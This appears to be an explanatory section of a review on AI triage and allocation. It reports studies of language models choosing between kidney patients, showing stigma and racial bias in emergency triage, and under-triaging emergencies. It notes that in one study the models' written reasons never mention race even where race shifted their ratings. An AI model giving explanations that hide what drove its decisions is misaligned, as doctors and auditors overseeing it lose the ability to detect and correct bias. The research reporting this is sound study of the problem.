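Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four studies of adults gave a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration, where 1 would be perfect. In four direct comparisons, the AI models' AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

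Ashour and El-Banna conclude that this does not establish better outcomes for patients or readiness for routine use. Few of the studies tested a model in new hospitals or reported calibration properly. A high AUC also does not determine what level of risk should move someone to the front, which is a value judgment. In their exploratory projections, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more. If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, that is three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical illness caught. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but each false alarm makes someone else wait longer.

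Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advised triage nurses in practice. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Speed also matters for fairness, because a low place in the queue does less harm when the queue is shorter.

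Ordering a queue differs from denying treatment because everyone in the queue can expect to reach the front. If a department can treat 110 patients a day and 100 arrive, the ranking determines only who waits longest, but if there are 80 livers for 100 patients, 20 will go without one however they are ranked. A nurse who sees a waiting patient getting worse can also correct a mistake in the ranking, while a patient refused the last ventilator may die before anyone reviews the decision.

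But the difference is one of degree. A patient with sepsis or a stroke can die during a long wait, and some people give up and go home. A young adult on the liver list is also formally in a queue, but patients with higher scores keep joining ahead of her.

In emergency departments, researchers have mainly been the ones to raise the question of values, and Ashour and El-Banna want audits to check whether the models work equally well for different groups. An individual patient would find it much harder to notice a problem. Stanford's residents could read a list of names, and Meredith could enter her details into a calculator, but someone who has waited five hours with chest pain sees only other people going in first and cannot tell whether a model, a nurse or a busy night caused the wait.

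## Tests of AI models on triage choices

Researchers can test a triage model by changing one fact about a patient and running it again to see whether its answer changes. They have recently done this with large language models, which hospitals already use to draft notes and suggest diagnoses. Anyone can ask such a model which of two patients should come first, even if its developers never considered the question. The main tests concern donated kidneys, rare diseases and emergency queues rather than ventilators, but the choices are similar.

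### How the tests work

A typical test describes two patients who need the same treatment and tells the model to choose one. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so researchers repeat the question, often in a fresh conversation each time, and count the answers. To measure how much a fact affects the choice, they change it and leave every other word the same. Suppose a model chooses a man in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 60 of 100 after the researchers add that he smokes. Mentioning smoking has then lowered his chance of being chosen by about 30 percentage points.

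Some tests have a right answer because the researchers know how ill the patients were or which of them later got worse. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes an early one with 10,000 pairs of emergency visits, in which a model judged urgency about as well as a physician who reviewed the records. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handle missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning does, so hospitals have reason to consider them.

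When a choice has no right answer, researchers usually compare the model's answers with those of people who were asked the same question. A model can be good at predicting which patients will deteriorate and still make unusual choices about who should get a kidney.

### Age, alcohol and dependents

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 choices between kidney patients to models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. They ran the set 60 times for each model. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents, and in nine of the choices they differed in only one of these.

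The models mostly agreed with the human majority that a younger patient should come before an older one, and a light drinker before a heavy one. They agreed less with people about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. Each model's answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 choices, the minority choice made up 17.3% of people's answers and between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers, depending on the model.

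Dickerson and colleagues then gave the models the 28 pairs of patients from the earlier kidney exchange study. Most people gave age more weight than drinking, but many of the models gave drinking more weight. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose a light drinker over a heavy one, regardless of the patients' ages and health. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient.

About 60% of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker, according to the earlier study's estimate. DeepSeek would always choose the younger patient, and Llama would always choose the older one. If many hospitals used DeepSeek, they would all choose the younger patient every time, even though about 40% of people disagree. Doctors hold different opinions, so some of them would choose the older patient.

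When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people usually agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, the models often disagreed with most people. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they could work after the transplant, and less to waiting time. A developer who tested a model only on obvious cases could therefore wrongly conclude that it shared the public's values.

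When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing a patient, people used it in most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Other wordings of the option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", changed how often a few models declined to choose, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, but none made indecision common.

### Blame without consequences

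Newer models behaved very differently in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study by three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In their main scenario, two patients need a kidney, and the one who goes without will probably die within a year. One patient used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which can damage the kidneys, but has since stopped. The other never did any of these things, and both have the same prospects.

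People and models agreed that patients are responsible for their unhealthy behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, but disagreed about whether it should affect who gets a kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient with no unhealthy history. Models did so in 9.4% of trials with reasoning switched on and 24.7% without it. Overall, the models chose to allocate the kidney at random in 82.6% of trials. They also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

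Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the wording explained the contrast with the earlier study. They replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" and with "leave it to chance", and the models still preferred to randomise. The researchers think the scenario matters more, because their two patients would do equally well and differ only in a way that the models refuse to act on. The earlier scenarios did not specify that a heavy drinker would do as well as a light one. But only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, was tested in both studies, so the results may also differ because developers changed how newer models respond.

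A few models did not follow the pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without an unhealthy history and never randomised. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human answers overall, but it gave the kidney to the patient with the unhealthy history in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

The models' choices also depended more than people's on whether patients had known the risks. Without extended reasoning, the models favoured the patient with no unhealthy history in 37.4% of trials when both patients had known the risks, but in 12.6% when neither had known or could easily have found out. People's answers barely changed. The models' pattern may be easier to defend, since it is hard to blame someone for a danger nobody had told them about.

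A model that disagrees with the public is not necessarily wrong. Most triage protocols also ignore blame, and New York's guidelines call for a lottery among patients with similar prospects. But New York's Task Force had an official role and published its reasons, whereas no public body chose the models' preference for lotteries. Surveys suggest that lotteries are the method people like least. A hospital that accepted the models' preference should not use a language model to draw the lots. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which language models failed to choose at random in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

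### Equal shares and the person who decides

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, looked for general principles behind such choices. They wrote 208 cases with the help of GPT-4.1 and had six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds check them. Each case offers two defensible actions that serve different principles, drawn from a set of four: respect for the patient's wishes, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, and justice.

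All 11 models that Zhao and colleagues tested favoured justice over the other principles. Justice can mean helping those in greatest need, correcting a disadvantage, sharing equally or producing the most benefit overall. The models mostly favoured equal sharing and gave little weight to how ill a patient was. A hospital that relied on such a model might give a patient who will soon die without a drug much the same priority as one who can wait, which few triage protocols would allow.

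The models' choices also varied with who was deciding. They favoured justice when a committee decided, but shifted towards the patient's good when clinicians decided and towards the patient's wishes when the patient did. A family and a hospital committee that asked the same model about the same patient might therefore each get an answer close to their own usual view.

A committee decided about 60% of the cases for which the researchers could identify a decider, so justice might have had a smaller lead in the main result with more cases about individual patients. Committee cases may also have differed in other ways, such as cost, because Zhao and colleagues identified the decider from the finished cases instead of changing only the decider within the same case.

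Both this study and *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When choosing between kidney patients, the models ranked them by facts such as age and drinking and hardly ever chose to flip a coin. In the rare-disease cases, they preferred to share equally. Saying that one of these models "believes in equality" would fit its rare-disease answers but mislead a hospital that asked it a different set of questions.

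### Changing a model's priorities

A hospital that disliked a model's priorities could fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the choices the hospital wanted. Dickerson and colleagues tried this on four open models. They used the decisions of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients, training on each person's first 30 decisions and testing on the last ten.

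Before training, the models predicted between 54% and 58% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. After training, they predicted between 69% and 77%. Because people disagreed, no model could get close to 100% without information about whose choice it was predicting. The models also learned to flip a coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

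A simple decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 77.6% of the choices, slightly more than the best language model. The language model was harder to check and no more accurate at predicting the public's choices from a few known facts.

A cheaper method is to tell the model what to prioritise. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that capable models all ranked patients well by urgency but made different trade-offs when turning a ranking into a decision. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the chance that a patient is critically ill, *M* the harm of making such a patient wait, and *F* the harm of rushing in someone who could have waited. Sending the patient straight in does less expected harm if

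*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the patient should go straight in when the risk of an emergency is above 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Two models could both put a woman's risk at 15%, but the one using the 10% threshold would send her straight in and the one using the 20% threshold would tell her to wait. Neither recommendation is a medical mistake, and a test of how well the models predict risk would not distinguish them.

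*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* recommends that hospitals tell models in ordinary language how much worse one error is than the other. Models respond to such instructions, but not always precisely, so the study also recommends testing whether each model makes the trade-off it was told to make. The military system built for the In the Moment programme avoids part of this problem by using a separate calculation for the final choice.

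### Labels in emergency records

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of impartiality by Philip Jarrett and colleagues. They used emergency department records from California and Massachusetts to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, then had three open-source models choose which patient in each pair should come first. When given only neutral clinical information, the models chose the higher-risk patient much more often than chance.

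Jarrett and colleagues then added details to the records. The news report by Alexander (2026), *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, gives the results of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. The results varied a good deal between models.

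Some of these reversals could be reasonable. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, even an ideal forecaster would rank them lower and sometimes be wrong. The researchers therefore compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions. The stigmatising version had a larger harmful effect in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

This comparison is also imperfect. One neutral description was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", and its stigmatising counterpart was "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", so the facts differ as well as the tone. Still, recent heroin use is hardly a reason to expect someone to stay well, and stigma seems the likelier explanation. UT Southwestern compares the effect with how emergency staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers". The models may have learned this pattern from what people write.

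The way symptoms are described can also affect the advice AI gives the public. OpenAI launched the consumer tool ChatGPT Health in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 invented cases, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, while race and gender had no significant effect. An effect of that size would raise the share of patients given less urgent advice from, for example, 10% to about 57%.

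The job applicants who expected a machine to ignore their charm may therefore have been wrong about language models. Unlike a SOFA score, which is based on clinical measurements such as creatinine level, a language model's output can depend on how patients describe their symptoms. A patient who plays down chest pain may lose priority to one who describes it vividly.

Some psychiatric conditions count as disabilities under American law, so Jarrett's results are partly relevant to disability. The kidney studies did not vary disability, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to it. Researchers could test this directly by adding cerebral palsy to one of two records with equal organ function and prospects, then checking whether the model's choice changed. They would also need pairs in which a disability does lower the chance of survival. A model that ignored the disability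 in those pairs would predict survival poorly. A model that lowered the disabled patient's priority in both sets of pairs would be relying on a stereotype.

### The same case with a different race

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Five models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, rated each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Black and White versions of a case got different ratings in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

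Chance explains some of the differences in ratings, since the models' answers vary anyway. But if chance were the only cause, patients of each race would be rated more urgent about equally often. Llama gave different ratings 110 times, and it rated the Black patient as more urgent in 99 of those cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports a larger test with nine models and 1.7 million recommendations, in which a patient's social or demographic background also occasionally changed triage priorities.

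Wang and colleagues tested whether a team of models would correct such errors. They had five copies of the same model discuss each case for two rounds before a final step combined their ratings. They tried four arrangements, which differed in who could read whose answers. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team rated Black patients as more urgent on average. The gaps were small, with the largest at 0.069 of a level, equivalent to about seven in every 100 patients moving up one level when their race was recorded as Black.

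An ordinary accuracy check can miss this. Suppose an auditor knows the correct triage level for each of four invented cases and runs each case twice, once with a White patient and once with a Black patient.

| Case | Correct level | Rating as White | Rating as Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct ratings | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average size of error | | 0.25 levels | 0.25 levels |

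The model is equally accurate for both races, so it passes the audit. But in case 1, a White patient who needs care quickly waits longer than a Black patient with the same symptoms, and in case 2, a Black patient goes ahead of a White patient with the same need. The auditor could get a hint of this by checking the direction of the errors, because the model rates White patients too low and Black patients too high. To see that race caused the difference, the auditor has to compare two versions of a case that differ only in race, but a hospital's records contain only one version of each patient.

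The real models resembled this one. Each model's average error for Black and White patients differed by no more than 0.034 levels.

Simple remedies mostly failed to narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues instructed the final step to be fair and, separately, removed every mention of race from its input. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, because race had already affected the ratings that the team members passed on. Instructing every member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

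Removing race from the record before any model read it eliminated the racial gap and left accuracy about the same. This works only if nothing else in the record suggests the patient's race. Wang and colleagues prefer to show each team member a version of the record with a different race. When all the members could read one another's answers, this reduced the gap between those who saw a Black patient and those who saw a White one by 67% to 94%.

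Human triage seems to err against Black patients, so some people might welcome a model that puts them slightly ahead. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites research on more than five million American emergency visits, in which staff gave the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a priority. Wang and colleagues reply that care should depend on need, and that rating one group as too urgent uses up capacity that other patients need. A hospital could still decide openly to offset a known human bias, as it could decide to adjust SOFA scores by race. In these tests, nobody chose the adjustment, and its size varied with the model and with how the team was organised.

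### Are a model's values open to inspection?

Supporters of AI allocation can point out that researchers found all this by rerunning cases, which they can't do with a doctor. In this respect, a model's choices are easier to examine than a doctor's.

A model's explanations are sometimes informative as well. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before answering, in cases where a model had rated a patient as highly responsible for the illness but still chose a random draw. In most of these cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. That fits both the choices and the separate ratings of what would be unfair.

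But Wang and colleagues found that models' explanations can leave out the influence of race. They asked two models, Qwen and Mistral, to give reasons for their ratings. In 62 of 720 paired runs, the final level differed between the Black and White versions of a case, yet none of the 1,983 reasons behind those differences mentions race. Some of the differences must have been due to chance, in which case race had no influence to mention. However, chance cannot explain the pattern in the main test, where these two models gave different ratings 258 times and favoured the Black version in 207. A doctor who read all the reasons for one patient would have found sensible remarks about symptoms and no sign that race had mattered.

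Tests also have to match the way a hospital will use the model. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less willing to say a patient was "at fault" for missing out on a kidney than to say the patient was "responsible" for it, although people treated the two words much alike. An auditor who asked about fault could therefore judge a model to be more lenient than an auditor who asked about responsibility would. The medical setting can matter too. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew lots in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but in 85% of hip surgery trials it chose the patient who had not smoked. That choice may be defensible, since smoking makes wounds heal badly after surgery, but an auditor could not have predicted it from the kidney results.

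Testing one model also reveals little about how a team of models behaves. In Wang and colleagues' study, models working alone treated men and women about equally. When one member of a team acted as a hub, the members began to favour men for scans during the discussion, but the difference had disappeared by the final decision. An auditor who checked only the single model and the team's final decision would have missed this difference.

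A hospital could have a language model fill in a published points table from the patient's notes, which would keep some of the openness of such a table. Relatives could then check each entry against the record, but stigmatising words in the notes might still affect entries that require judgment, such as a frailty rating.
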